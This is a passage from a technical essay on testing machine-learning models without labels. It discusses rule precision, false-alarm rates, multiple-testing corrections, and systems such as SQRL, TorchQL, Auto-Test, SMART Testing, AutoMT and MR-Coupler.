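| A pedestrian who is central in one frame, present in the next and missing from the third | 627 | 4% | 1.7 hours |

The query for changing numbers still finds many correct predictions, because people walk into and out of view. The final query follows individual people by matching their boxes between frames. It also requires each person to start near the centre of the picture, which excludes most people leaving it. The query took about 43 seconds to run. A straightforward Python version had not finished after 10 minutes, and speeding it up took another 24 lines of code.

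The case study checks a broader version of the rule instead of counting the real faults among the 627 frames. This version covers all kinds of object and finds 6,264 disappearances. People had labelled the true objects in 113 of the frames where something disappeared, and the detector had missed an object in 71 of them, a precision of 63%.

If the pedestrian rule were equally precise, about 390 of the 627 frames would contain real faults. The precision was estimated from only 113 labelled frames, and that uncertainty alone gives a range of roughly 330 to 450. Pedestrians may also differ from other objects, for instance by disappearing behind parked cars more often than vans do, which would cause more false alarms.

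The broader rule found only 5% of the 1,388 objects that the detector got wrong in the labelled frames. Another query looked for vehicles moving implausibly fast, with the limit set at the 99th percentile of speed. All 36 of the labelled frames it found contained errors, but it found less than 3% of the total. A person thought of this rule and took the threshold from the data, as in SQRL.

Naik and colleagues also tested how easily people could write such rules. Ten participants, all new to TorchQL, tried without using the correct labels to find sequences of wildlife photographs in which a model had misidentified at least one animal. Seven produced a working rule, taking between five minutes and two hours, with an average of a little under an hour. Five of the seven based their rules on the idea that a sequence should contain only one species, and these rules had a precision of 91%. Another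 participant's rule, based on when the photographs were taken, had a precision of only 60%.

Writing as many rules as SQRL generated for street scenes would take 210 hours at 50 minutes per rule, though practice would shorten this. Adding people may not add many different rules, since five of the seven participants wrote the same one.

People also make mistakes when they state bounds from memory. *TorchQL* gives the range of the Glasgow Coma Scale as 1 to 15, although SQRL had found the correct lower bound of 3 from patient records.

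### The cost of examining violations

Generating rules without reviewing them can leave more work for the people who read the results. In their study of SQRL, Naik and colleagues counted 1,561 violations by EfficientPS on 200 images from KITTI. Examining them at 30 seconds each would take 13 hours, compared with about two hours to review all 252 rules beforehand. The 157,772 violations in the intensive-care task would take about 1,300 hours. One wrong output can break several rules, so grouping the violations by output would save some of this time.

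More rules also produce more false alarms. Each car box is subject to 36 of SQRL's rules. If each rule excludes 2% of correct boxes, 1,000 correct boxes produce about 720 false alarms. If the rules tend to exclude the same boxes, the total is the same but fewer boxes are affected.

Testers can estimate a rule's precision by checking a random sample of what it flags. In a wildlife dataset, a TorchQL query found 280 photographs that appeared empty but were labelled with an animal's name. The researchers inspected 20 at random and found that 17 were real labelling errors, a precision of 85% with a plausible range from about 62% to 97%. Such a sample is enough to decide whether a rule is worth keeping, but someone still has to check the other 260 photographs to correct the labels.

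Developers of static analysis tools, which search source code for bugs without running it, have long experience of how many false alarms engineers tolerate. Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010), in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, describe selling such a tool at Coverity. They found that when more than 30% of reports were false, users began to ignore the tool and dismiss real bugs. For established checks, they aimed to keep false reports below 20%. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018), in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, report a stricter limit of 10% for checks that developers see during code review.

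The TorchQL rule about disappearing objects, with 37% false alarms, would exceed all of these limits. The least precise handwritten model assertion, with 12%, would meet Coverity's target but not Google's. The comparison is approximate, since a team looking for dangerous faults in a self-driving car may accept more false alarms than a programmer who wants to finish a code review.

An exception rate of 2% can produce more false alarms than these limits allow. Suppose that a detector draws 10,000 boxes, of which 500 are wrong, and that a rule catches 39% of the wrong ones. The rule catches 195 faults but also flags 2% of the 9,500 correct boxes, which adds 190 false alarms, so 49% of its violations are false. To keep that share below 20%, the rule could exclude at most about 0.5% of correct boxes, and to keep it below 10%, about 0.2%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the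 rule would catch as many faults with wider bounds.

Google's limit applies to what Sadowski and colleagues call effective false positives, which are reports that lead to no useful action by developers. Even a technically correct report can count as one. For example, if a rule about box positions mainly reflects the camera's height, it may correctly flag unusual boxes without giving developers anything to fix. Unless a reviewer rejects that rule, developers have to dismiss its violations one by one.

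## Trade-offs between the three requirements

A rule with wider bounds raises fewer false alarms but misses more faults. The numbers of false alarms and missed faults also depend on how often the model is wrong and how well the statistic separates wrong outputs from correct ones. Complicated rules need more data because they leave fewer examples for setting each bound. In a large collection of rules, the false alarms add up.

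### Wider bounds and missed faults

Suppose that a share π of a model's outputs is wrong, that a rule catches a share *d* of the wrong ones, and that correct outputs break the rule at its exception rate, δ. Of *N* outputs, *N*π*d* are then faults that break the rule, and *N*(1 − π)δ are false alarms. Dividing the first number by the total gives the rule's precision:

precision = π*d* / [π*d* + (1 − π)δ]

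Suppose the statistic follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for correct outputs and on 3 for wrong ones. The rule's bounds are equally far above and below 0. The table gives the results for 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong.

| Exception rate | Bounds | Faults caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±1.64 | 456 (91%) | 950 | 32% |
| 2% | ±2.33 | 375 (75%) | 190 | 66% |
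| 0.2% | ±3.09 | 232 (46%) | 19 | 92% |

Lowering the exception rate from 10% to 2% loses 81 faults and removes 760 false alarms, more than nine for each fault lost. Lowering it again to 0.2% loses another 143 faults but removes only 171 false alarms. A rate of 10% is therefore hard to defend here, while the choice between 2% and 0.2% depends on how much harm a missed fault does. SQRL used the same 98% target for street scenes and financial news, although the harm from a missed fault is very different in the two domains.

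A rule's precision also falls as the model improves, because there are fewer faults to find. If only 0.5% of outputs are wrong, the rule with a 2% exception rate catches about 37 of 50 faults and still raises 199 false alarms, so its precision drops from 66% to 16%.

Specialists in network intrusion detection call this the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 argument that intrusion detection needs a very low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Axelsson uses the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that wrongly gives 1% of healthy people a positive result. Even if the test finds every case, it gives about 100 false positives for each true one.

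*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports this problem with a detector of malicious commands, which produced far more false positives than expected. It nevertheless advises against tightening such a detector too far, because analysts can sift through false alarms but cannot investigate an attack that the detector missed. Coverity, by contrast, found that programmers ignored a tool that raised too many false alarms. Both can be right, because reading alerts is a security analyst's job, whereas a programmer has other work to do.

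These figures all assume a fixed statistic, and a better statistic can improve both validity and expressivity. Suppose each output has two independent statistics like the one above, and a fault shifts both by 3. With an overall exception rate of 0.2%, a rule about one statistic catches 46% of faults. Two separate rules, each with an exception rate of 0.1%, together catch 62%, and a single rule about the sum of the statistics catches 88%. So expressivity competes with validity only when the tester has to narrow the bounds to get it. Finding a good combination requires some examples of faults, which GenMorph gets from its mutants.

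### Finer groups and fewer examples

SQRL's pair rules look for a better statistic in another way, by sorting examples into groups and bounding each group separately. This uses up data. With 200 examples in a single group, the range from the lowest to the highest value covers 199/201, or 99.0%, of new examples on average. With the same examples in four groups of 50, the range in each group covers 49/51, or 96.1%. For *n* examples in *g* equal groups, the average share of correct outputs outside the range is

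2*g* / (*n* + *g*)

Doubling the number of groups almost doubles the false alarms, as long as the groups are large. Keeping average coverage at 98% takes 99 examples per group, or 396 for four groups. A rule about three statistics would need 16 groups, which takes 1,584 examples.

Grouping is worth this drawback only if it narrows the bounds enough. Suppose that a fault raises the statistic by 1.5 standard deviations. If the standard deviation within each group is half the overall one, the same fault raises the statistic by three within-group standard deviations. If the grouping is unrelated to the statistic, the fault is no easier to detect. The table compares the two cases for 10,000 outputs with 500 faults, assuming normal distributions and bounds set at the lowest and highest values among the available examples.

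| How the 200 examples are used | Faults caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 61 | 95 | 39% |
| Four groups, each varying half as much | 377 | 373 | 50% |
| Four groups unrelated to the statistic | 125 | 373 | 25% |

The useful grouping has four times as many false alarms as the single group, but its violations are more likely to be faults because it catches six times as many faults. A tester who looked only at coverage would have rejected it. The unrelated grouping reduces coverage just as much and also lowers precision.

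SQRL's schema calls for every ordered pair of statistics, so its collection includes groupings of both closely and weakly related statistics. For instance, the width of a car in an image is closely related to how low the car is in the image, and probably much less to how far left it is. With enough data, both groupings would pass a coverage check, so distinguishing them requires some measure of the faults they catch.

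### More rules and more false alarms

Checking the coverage of a large number of rules takes surprisingly little extra data. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a share measured on a sample is likely to be from the true share. If a tester measures a rule's coverage on *n* independent examples that played no part in setting its bounds, the chance that the estimate is off by *t* or more is at most

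2 exp(−2*nt*²)

For a 5% chance of being off by one percentage point, *n* is ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400.

With *M* rules, the tester wants every estimate to be accurate at the same time. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances, however closely they are connected. This is the union bound. It lets the tester allow each rule a 5%/*M* chance of a bad estimate, and the required number of examples becomes

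*n* = ln(2*M*/0.05) / (2*t*²)

*M* appears only inside a logarithm, so *n* grows slowly.

| Number of rules | Held-out examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18,400 |
| 252 (SQRL's street scenes) | 46,100 |
| 292,129 (SQRL's heart disease) | 81,400 |

Checking 292,129 rules takes only about 4.4 times as much data as checking one, because the same examples can be used for every rule. The inequality overestimates the data needed when shares are close to 100%. For one rule with 98% coverage, the usual bell-curve approximation gives a requirement of only about 750 examples.

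Each of the 81,400 examples must be something the rule applies to. For a rule about riders, that means 81,400 riders. A heart-disease rule applies to a batch of 4,096 patients, so 81,400 batches with no patient in common would require 333 million people.

Knowing each rule's coverage does not reduce the false alarms. With 98% coverage each, SQRL's 36 rules about cars still raise an average of 0.72 false alarms per correct box. Overlap between the rules doesn't change this average, only how many boxes the false alarms fall on. If all 36 rules reject the same boxes, 2% of correct boxes break every rule. If no two rules reject the same box, 72% of correct boxes break exactly one. If the rules are independent, about 52% of correct boxes break at least one.

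Using SQRL, Naik and colleagues counted an average of 7.8 rule violations per image when EfficientPS ran on KITTI. At 0.72 violations per correct box, a perfect detector would average the same number on images with about 11 objects each. The count therefore needs a baseline, such as the number of violations among the hand-drawn boxes in the same images.

### Correcting for many tests

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, a program that searches labelled data for groups of examples on which a model does badly. In census data, for instance, a model that predicted people's incomes did worse for people with doctorates than for people in general. A search may test thousands of groups, and errors accumulate over many tests, a problem statisticians have long dealt with. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a group,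 eight independent tests have a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of at least one wrong report.

If all 292,129 heart-disease rules fell just short of 98% coverage, and a test wrongly accepted such rules 5% of the time, about 14,600 would pass.

The Bonferroni correction, which is based on the union bound, prevents this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 292,129 rules, each rule must hold on 772 held-out examples without a violation to show 98% coverage, up from 149 for a single rule. That is still a modest amount of data, but good rules now fail much more often. A rule with a true coverage of 99% has a 22% chance of holding on all 149 examples, but only a 0.04% chance of holding on all 772. Even a rule with 99.9% coverage passes only 46% of the time, down from 86%. A rule that no output can break always passes, so a strict test favours vacuous rules. The tester can avoid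 this by collecting more examples and tolerating some violations.

One can also apply the correction to the bounds. For at most 2% of correct boxes to break any of 36 rules, each rule may exclude only 2%/36, or 0.056%. In the earlier bell-curve example, this lowers the share of faults a single rule catches from 75% to 33%. The loss is smaller if the same fault shows up in several statistics. Setting such extreme bounds also takes more data. The full range needs 3,599 examples to reach 99.944% coverage on average, compared with 99 examples for 98%. A pair rule with four groups would need 14,396.

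A less drastic approach is to accept some false alarms and control their share among the reports. The false discovery rate is the expected share of correct outputs among those a procedure flags. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) justify controlling this rate with the example of a bank that screens transactions for fraud. Someone has to review each flagged transaction and perhaps call the customer, so the bank wants most of that work to be worthwhile.

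The method first gives each output a p-value, which is small if few correct examples look as unusual. If *j* of *n* correct examples are at least as unusual as the output, its p-value is (1 + *j*)/(*n* + 1). The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *k*α/*m*, where α is the target rate. It flags the outputs with the *k* smallest p-values. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.2 and 0.6 and α at 5%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags three outputs. The Bonferroni correction would compare every p-value with the first limit, 0.01, and flag one.

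The next table applies both methods to the 10,000 outputs of the bell-curve example, with 500 faults and a single statistic.

| Method | Resulting exception rate | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 2% rule | 2% | 375 | 190 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, α = 10% | about 0.28% | 252 | 26 |
| Bonferroni, 5% chance of any false alarm | 0.0005% | 29 | almost always none |

A tester who knew the fault rate could have matched the Benjamini–Hochberg result with a fixed exception rate of 0.28%. The procedure sets the threshold from the outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the fault rate. If the model improved until only 50 of the 10,000 outputs were wrong, the procedure would lower the exception rate to about 0.01% and flag about 10 faults and one correct output. A fixed rate of 2% would flag 37 faults and 199 correct outputs.

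However, the guarantee holds only on average. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) criticizes existing methods for this, since a tester who runs the procedure once cares about the share of false alarms in that one list. Bates and colleagues raise the related concern that all the p-values depend on the same set of comparison examples, so an unlucky set can make them too small again and again. They propose p-values that remain valid for a chosen share of comparison sets, though tests that use them sometimes catch fewer outliers.

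Sharing the comparison examples also makes the p-values depend on each other, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats as the main difficulty in this kind of testing. Bates and colleagues proved that Benjamini–Hochberg keeps its average guarantee despite this dependence. But Fisher's method, which combines many p-values to test whether a set contains any outliers, loses its guarantee. With three times as many outputs as comparison examples, its nominal 5% error rate is actually 20.5%. A tester who pools violations to decide whether a whole batch is abnormal could underestimate the error rate in the same way.

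Both corrections assume that the tester knows how many tests there will be, which isn't the case for someone who keeps adding statistics to a rule schema. For Slice Finder, Chung and colleagues used α-investing, which starts with a budget of permitted error, uses some on each test and adds to the budget after each discovery. It works best if the most promising tests come first, so Slice Finder begins with large groups. A generator can also make any correction less strict by testing fewer rules, for instance by using background knowledge to leave out unlikely ones.

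### How Auto-Test learns constraints

*Auto-Test* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses these conflicts together with a system that learns rules, called constraints, for finding errors in spreadsheets and database tables. The system checks stored data rather than a model's outputs, but the requirements are much the same because Excel users will not write or review constraints for each table.

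One constraint, named r4, concerns columns of city names. It relies on Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns text into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how far apart two phrases are in meaning. The constraint has two steps:

- If at least 80% of the values in a column are within a distance of 1.2 from "seattle", the constraint applies to the column.
- It then flags any value in the column that is more than 1.35 from "seattle".

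In one real column, it flagged the misspelling "farimont" but not "shakopee", an uncommon but correct name whose distance was between 1.2 and 1.35. This gap allows for unusual correct values, much as the exception rate does in a quantile rule.

Auto-Test has 2,252 ways of measuring distance, including 2,000 based on randomly chosen words such as "seattle". Combining them with different thresholds gives more than 100,000 candidate constraints. Auto-Test tries these on a large collection of columns, such as one with about 248,000 columns from relational databases. Nobody has marked the errors in this collection, but a manual check of a sample suggested that about 98% of columns have none. Therefore, a constraint that often flags something in the columns it applies to is probably bad.

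For r4, Chen and colleagues give these counts:

| | Columns the constraint applies to | Other columns |
|---|---|---|
| At least one value beyond 1.35 | 10 | 160,000 |
| No value beyond 1.35 | 990 | 40,000 |

City columns contain a distant value 1% of the time and other columns 80% of the time. Auto-Test measures the difference between such shares with Cohen's *h*, which here is

*h* = 2 × |arcsin √0.01 − arcsin √0.80| = 2.01

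and it keeps only candidates with a value of at least 0.8, by convention a large difference. It also requires the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level in a chi-squared test.

Each constraint gets a confidence, which is the estimated chance that it raises no false alarm in a column it applies to. Auto-Test uses a cautious estimate, the lower end of a Wilson interval, so a few lucky cases can't give a constraint a high score. A constraint that applied to 25 columns and flagged nothing would score 0.90, and it would need 134 such columns to score 0.98. The counts in the table also give about 0.98, but Chen and colleagues list r4's confidence as 0.88, so the counts are probably only an illustration.

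Chen and colleagues describe no correction for testing over 100,000 candidates. If all of them were worthless, the chi-squared test alone would pass about 5,000. The requirement of a large difference seems to screen out many of the false positives that a correction would. When they added 1,000 candidates that measured distance with random numbers, significance alone should have let through about 50, but the tests rejected all 1,000.

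### Choosing constraints within a budget

Tens of thousands of candidate constraints pass the tests, and many of them catch the same errors. Auto-Test has to choose a smaller set that catches as many errors as possible. It estimates what each constraint would catch by inserting a value from one column into another, such as a month into a column of cities. In a manual check of 100 of these columns, the inserted value was a recognisable error in 97.

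By default, the selected set may contain at most 500 constraints, and their false-positive rates may add up to at most 0.1. A constraint's false-positive rate is the share of all columns that it wrongly flags. Chen and colleagues use a union-bound argument to justify adding the rates, since the share of columns that the whole set wrongly flags can't exceed the sum. The limit on the sum is cautious because a column that two similar constraints both wrongly flag counts twice.

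Finding the best set of constraints is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Auto-Test first solves an easier version in which it may include a fraction of a constraint. It then includes each constraint in full with a probability equal to its fraction. On average, the resulting set catches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, as many inserted errors as the best possible set, and under standard assumptions no efficient method can guarantee more. The limits on size and false positives also hold only on average, so a particular set may exceed them.

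Even a set that meets the limit could flag many correct columns. One of Auto-Test's benchmarks has 47 columns with errors and 1,153 without. A false-positive rate of 10% would produce about 115 false alarms, so precision would be 29% even if the constraints found all 47 columns with errors. Auto-Test therefore also ranks its detections by confidence, and Fine-Select, a refined version of the selection method, is designed to preserve the ranking that the full collection would give.

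### Results on 2,400 columns

The two benchmarks, one from spreadsheets and the other from relational tables, each contain 1,200 columns that people checked for errors. Chen and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of errors found, at 80% precision. Fine-Select scored 0.34 on spreadsheets and 0.21 on relational tables, which correspond to finding about 22% and 12% of the errors. An appendix gives higher scores of 0.54 and 0.32 for what appears to be the same comparison, without explaining the difference.

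No other method scored above 0.09 at that precision. The version of GPT-4 that Chen and colleagues used in June 2024 found around 80% of the errors but raised so many false alarms, often on code names and abbreviations, that it scored zero. That result is weak evidence about current language models.

Using more constraints did not help. The full collection of 26,673 constraints scored 0.23 on spreadsheets, while the 500 that Fine-Select chose scored 0.34. The two sets tied on relational tables. The quality of the training data mattered more. Constraints learned from spreadsheets, which contain more errors than relational tables, scored only 0.05 on the spreadsheet benchmark, worse than constraints learned from relational tables.

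On nine older data-cleaning datasets, the constraints flagged 183 values, and 174 of these (95%) were errors according to the existing labels. However, 161 of the 183 came from one dataset about films. In the other eight datasets, 14 of the 22 flagged values were errors according to the existing labels, and the count rose to 18 after Chen and colleagues corrected labels that had missed real mistakes.

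A second constraint about cities, r4′, shows how Auto-Test trades off false alarms against missed errors. Like the first, it uses the distance from "seattle", but with stricter thresholds.

| | r4 | r4′ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of values that must be close | 80% | 90% |
| Distance that counts as close | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Distance beyond which a value is flagged | 1.35 | 1.4 |
| Confidence | 0.88 | 0.93 |

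r4′ lowers the estimated chance of a false alarm in a column from 12% to 7%, but it applies to fewer columns and does not flag any value between 1.35 and 1.4, even a misspelling. Auto-Test can keep both constraints and give each value the confidence of the strictest one that flags it. "Farimont" breaks both and gets 0.93, while a value at 1.37 in the same column would get 0.88. Users who want few false alarms can then read only the values with the highest confidence.

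This quantifies the conflict but does not remove it, and the same is true of the false-positive budget. When Chen and colleagues varied that budget between 0.02 and 0.1, smaller values raised precision but reduced the number of errors found.

Auto-Test comes closer to settling the conflict over the number of rules. It shows that a program can generate thousands of candidates and discard nearly all of them without human review or any loss of quality. It avoids the complexity problem by limiting each constraint to one column. For relationships between columns, such as one between salary and tax rate that holds in 90% of rows, Chen and colleagues still want an expert to decide whether the relationship is a real constraint.

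Applying the method to a model's outputs would require a different source of practice errors. A constraint that catches an obvious mistake, such as a month in a column of cities, may miss the error when a detector draws a car-shaped box around a shed.

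## Rules proposed by language models

SQRL and Auto-Test can generate only rules that fit a template. SQRL's six statistics for street scenes each describe one box, so none of its rules could require a box labelled "rider" to overlap a box labelled "bicycle" or "motorcycle". A language model could suggest this rule because it has general knowledge of what a rider is. It could also leave out less meaningful rules, such as a limit on a car's width that depends on how far left it is.

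A rule suggested by a language model is not guaranteed to be valid. For example, the rule that a rider must overlap a bicycle or motorcycle fails whenever a parked car hides the bicycle, and how often that happens has to be measured on data. The language model can instead choose only the statistic, while a program takes the bound from training data, as SQRL does. If 98% of riders overlap a bicycle or motorcycle by at least 0.1, the bound becomes 0.1. But if 10% of riders have no visible bicycle or motorcycle, the bound falls to zero and the rule is vacuous.

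In AdaTest, a system from 2022, a language model proposed test sentences for another model, and a person decided which ones to keep. More recent systems try to automate that decision.

### The case against searching data alone

Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Testing*, argue that testers should use background knowledge to decide what to test. Their system, SMART Testing, looks for groups of examples on which a model does badly, as Slice Finder does. For each group *S*, it compares two hypotheses:

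H₀: μ_S = μ_D  and  H₁: μ_S ≠ μ_D

Here μ_S is the model's average error on the group and μ_D is its average error on the data as a whole.

Rauba and colleagues object that programs using only data test far too many groups. If a hospital has a model that predicts prostate cancer, a search through every column might suggest by chance that the model does badly for patients with a certain eye colour. Correcting for the number of tests would reduce false alarms but could make the search miss groups on which the model really does badly. Even a real difference may be meaningless in practice, for instance if it involves a combination of eye colour and height.

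SMART needs correct labels to measure the model's errors, so it does not solve the oracle problem. It might find that a model is less accurate for patients over 72, but unlike a rule about outputs, it can't flag individual predictions.

### How SMART Testing works

SMART has four steps:

1. **Hypothesis generation.** A language model reads a description of the dataset, including the column names, and any instructions from the user. It suggests where the tested model may fail and gives a reason for each suggestion.
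2. **Operationalisation.** The language model turns each suggestion into a condition on the data. For example, "elderly patients" becomes "age ≥ 72".
3. **Self-falsification.** SMART measures the tested model's accuracy on the examples that meet the condition. If it does not differ significantly from the overall accuracy, SMART rejects the hypothesis.
4. **Reporting.** SMART writes a report of the tests, their results and the suspected reasons for failure.

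Rauba and colleagues illustrate the steps with three hypotheses about a model trained on healthcare data.

| Patients for whom the model might do worse | Language model's reason | Condition | Difference in accuracy | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly patients | Age-related illnesses complicate prediction | Age ≥ 72 | 19.4 points | 0.000 | Supported |
| Patients with several illnesses | The illnesses may interact | At least 2 additional illnesses | 2.7 points | 0.900 | Not supported |
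| Patients under conservative management | Doctors may choose it for less predictable cases | Conservative management = 1 | 20.0 points | 0.000 | Supported |

The data do not support the hypothesis about several illnesses, although it sounds as plausible as the one about age. But a p-value of 0.9 does not prove that the model is equally accurate for these patients, because a test on a small group can miss a real difference.

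The published test also does not distinguish higher error from lower error. H₁ covers both, and the table gives absolute differences, so a group on which the model does unusually well could pass. A tester should check the direction of the difference before concluding that the model does worse on a group.

The third step tests the language model's suggestions independently only if it uses data that played no part in producing them. Before the language model makes its suggestions, SMART gives it information about the tested model's failures on the training data, so testing the suggestions on the same data would give them an unfair advantage. Rauba and colleagues describe using training data for this step in one passage and a validation set in another.

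### SMART's experiments

The main experiments used GPT-4 to propose hypotheses and compared SMART with five programs that search data without background knowledge. In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues added artificial, irrelevant columns to five datasets about loans, breast cancer, diabetes, criminal reoffending and education. The data-only programs often used these columns to define weak groups, and did so more often as more were added. SMART consistently avoided them. The experiment gives an advantage to a method that reads column names, and Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that SMART needs meaningful names to work well.

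Another experiment used prostate cancer data and four types of prediction model. The researchers used each method to pick the group that seemed weakest, then measured the difference in accuracy between that group and everyone else on new data.

| Method | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 37 points | 26 points |
| SMART without self-falsification | 17 points | 9 points |
| SliceLine, the best data-only program | 26 points | 18 points |
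| Slice Finder | 1 point | 0 points |

Results for the other two types of model matched those for logistic regression. Without the data check, SMART did worse than SliceLine, which searches the data, so SMART's advantage came from combining the language model's background knowledge with the check.

To measure missed faults, Rauba and colleagues simulated a dataset for predicting reoffending from gender, race, age, income and education. They then replaced some of the model's predictions for chosen groups with random ones. When they altered predictions for one group, SMART found it in all 20 runs, and DivExplorer, the best data-only program, missed it in one run (5%). That difference is too small to show much about which is better. With two groups, SMART missed 5% and DivExplorer 40%. With three, SMART missed 38% and the best data-only programs 68%.

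A language model might also propose certain groups because of stereotypes in its training text. Rauba and colleagues tested this by damaging predictions for either white or black people. When they damaged 1% of a group's predictions, SMART identified the correct group 78% of the time and the other group about 15% of the time. When they damaged 5% or more, it identified the correct group at least 98% of the time.

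### What background knowledge misses

Someone defending data-only generation could reply that the most important faults may be ones nobody expects. Rauba and colleagues give patient numbers as an example of an irrelevant column, but the numbers could matter if a hospital assigns them in order of arrival and changes its laboratory equipment after patient 6,000. A model trained mostly on earlier patients might then do badly on later ones. A search of every column could find that errors increase above 6,000, while a language model that treated patient numbers as irrelevant would not propose testing them.

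The simulation of missed faults does not resolve this objection, because gender, race, age, income and education are obvious attributes for a language model to propose. Using several language models may not help much either, because Rauba and colleagues found that openly available models proposed many of the same hypotheses as the model they normally used.

A tester could combine both approaches by checking the language model's suggestions first and using the remaining effort for a wider search. This order would suit α-investing, the method Slice Finder uses to control errors. Generating 100 hypotheses with SMART cost less than $0.50 in 2024, so most of the expense would be in collecting enough labelled data to test them.

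SMART works only on tables, but *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) applies a related idea to images. It matches training images to concepts described in words, then calculates how often the tested model fails when each concept is present. CAFD uses these failure rates, along with signals such as the model's uncertainty, to rank new images by how likely they are to reveal a fault. It needs labels to calculate the rates but not to rank the new images. The concepts come from an existing database, and CAFD cannot use concepts outside it.

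### Turning traffic laws into tests of driving models

Language models can also write metamorphic relations like those GenMorph finds by searching. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) points out that people usually guess such relations, mine them from other material or crowdsource them, which leaves their validity uncertain. Mathematical optimisation is a rare exception, because people can prove them from its theory. For instance, adding a restriction to a production plan can never increase the highest achievable profit.

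Early studies relied on people to check the relations that language models proposed. In one, described in *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026), experts reviewed ChatGPT's relations for nine software systems and concluded that human validation was necessary. The use of language models in metamorphic testing has since spread. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of 93 studies, found 34 that used them to automate parts of the process.

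In *AutoMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to models that control a car's speed and steering. They collected 38 traffic rules from Germany and 72 from California, and had three language models turn each one into a relation. For example, if a vehicle approaches an intersection and AutoMT adds a red light to the scene, the vehicle should slow down. GPT-4o then answered three questions about each relation, such as whether the relation agreed with the traffic rule, and AutoMT kept the version with the best score.

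Three experts reviewed the relations, and over 93% of their ratings for each region were "agree" or "strongly agree". Some exceptions depended on what the vehicle was already doing. For example, one relation required a vehicle to slow down when AutoMT added a 50 km/h speed limit sign, which makes no sense if the vehicle is already travelling at 40 km/h. AutoMT tries to avoid this by matching relations to suitable scenes.

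A valid relation can still produce an invalid test. To use a relation, AutoMT edits an image and generates a short video from it. Only 41% of the resulting tests for Germany and 48% for California passed automatic checks, mostly because the image editor failed to make the requested change. Tests based on nine relations that people had written for earlier studies had similar problems, with pass rates of 50% and 39%.

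Liang and colleagues then showed 15 drivers the results of 118 tests that had passed the checks. The drivers judged whether the model's behaviour was reasonable, and the researchers compared these judgements with those given by the relations.

| | Drivers judged the behaviour unreasonable | Drivers judged the behaviour reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Relation broken | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Relation satisfied | 19.0% | 36.9% |

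The drivers and the relations agreed in 66.2% of cases. Given how often each found a problem, they would have agreed in about 50% by chance. If the drivers were right, a third of the violations were false alarms and the relations missed 39% of the faults. In one false alarm, AutoMT added snow and the model kept the same speed, which the drivers considered safe. In one missed fault, the vehicle slowed for a red light, as the relation required, but did not stop.

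Expert approval of a relation therefore doesn't guarantee that its violations will be faults. The drivers' judgements are also an imperfect standard, since agreement among them was only fair, with a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Liang and colleagues also found that AutoMT's relations usually produced more violations than the nine written by people, with rates of 28% and 16% respectively for one model in Germany. But the drivers did not judge the tests that used the human-written relations, so it is unclear whether AutoMT found more faults or just raised more false alarms.

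### Generating tests for ordinary code

There is more evidence on machine-written tests for ordinary programs, where running the code is an easy way to check a test. *MR-Coupler* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) generates tests for Java code by looking for related functions. For example, encrypting a message and then decrypting it should return the original. The paper counts a test as valid if it ran, related the results of at least two function calls, and passed on the latest version of the program. When four language models were asked for such tests directly, between 41% and 55% of the tests were valid, compared with between 72% and 85% with MR-Coupler.

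Part of the improvement came from giving the language model better information, including pairs of related functions and examples of how to call them. MR-Coupler also filters the tests. It runs each one with about ten more inputs on both the original program and a deliberately damaged version, and discards the test if it passes more often on the damaged version.

Under one invalid relation, encrypting a message with a custom alphabet should give the same result as encrypting it with the default one. The relation held for only 20% of the inputs on the original program, but for all of them on the damaged version, because the function there ignored the custom alphabet. MR-Coupler therefore rejected the relation.

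The filter keeps tests that always pass on both versions, because the damage may not affect what they check. This also lets through vacuous tests, such as one that encrypts two messages and checks only that the combined length of the results is not negative. Such a test could still count as valid in the study. The tests detected 22 of 50 real bugs, which is better evidence that they are useful. Xu and colleagues assume that the latest program is probably correct, which would be much less safe to assume of a learned model.

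Property-based testing checks a condition that should hold for every input by having a program search for an input that breaks it. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, that reads Python code and its documentation, proposes properties, and writes and runs the tests. When a test fails, the agent decides whether it has found a real bug or should revise the test. Its instructions limit it to properties explicitly claimed for the code.

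The agent tested 100 Python packages and produced 984 bug reports. To estimate how many were valid, the researchers had the same language model score every report, then examined 50 chosen at random from the top-scoring 80%. They judged 56% of these to be real bugs (plausible range 42% to 70%) and 32% to be worth reporting to the developers. After they improved the scoring instructions, 21 reports received full marks, and 18 of those were valid.

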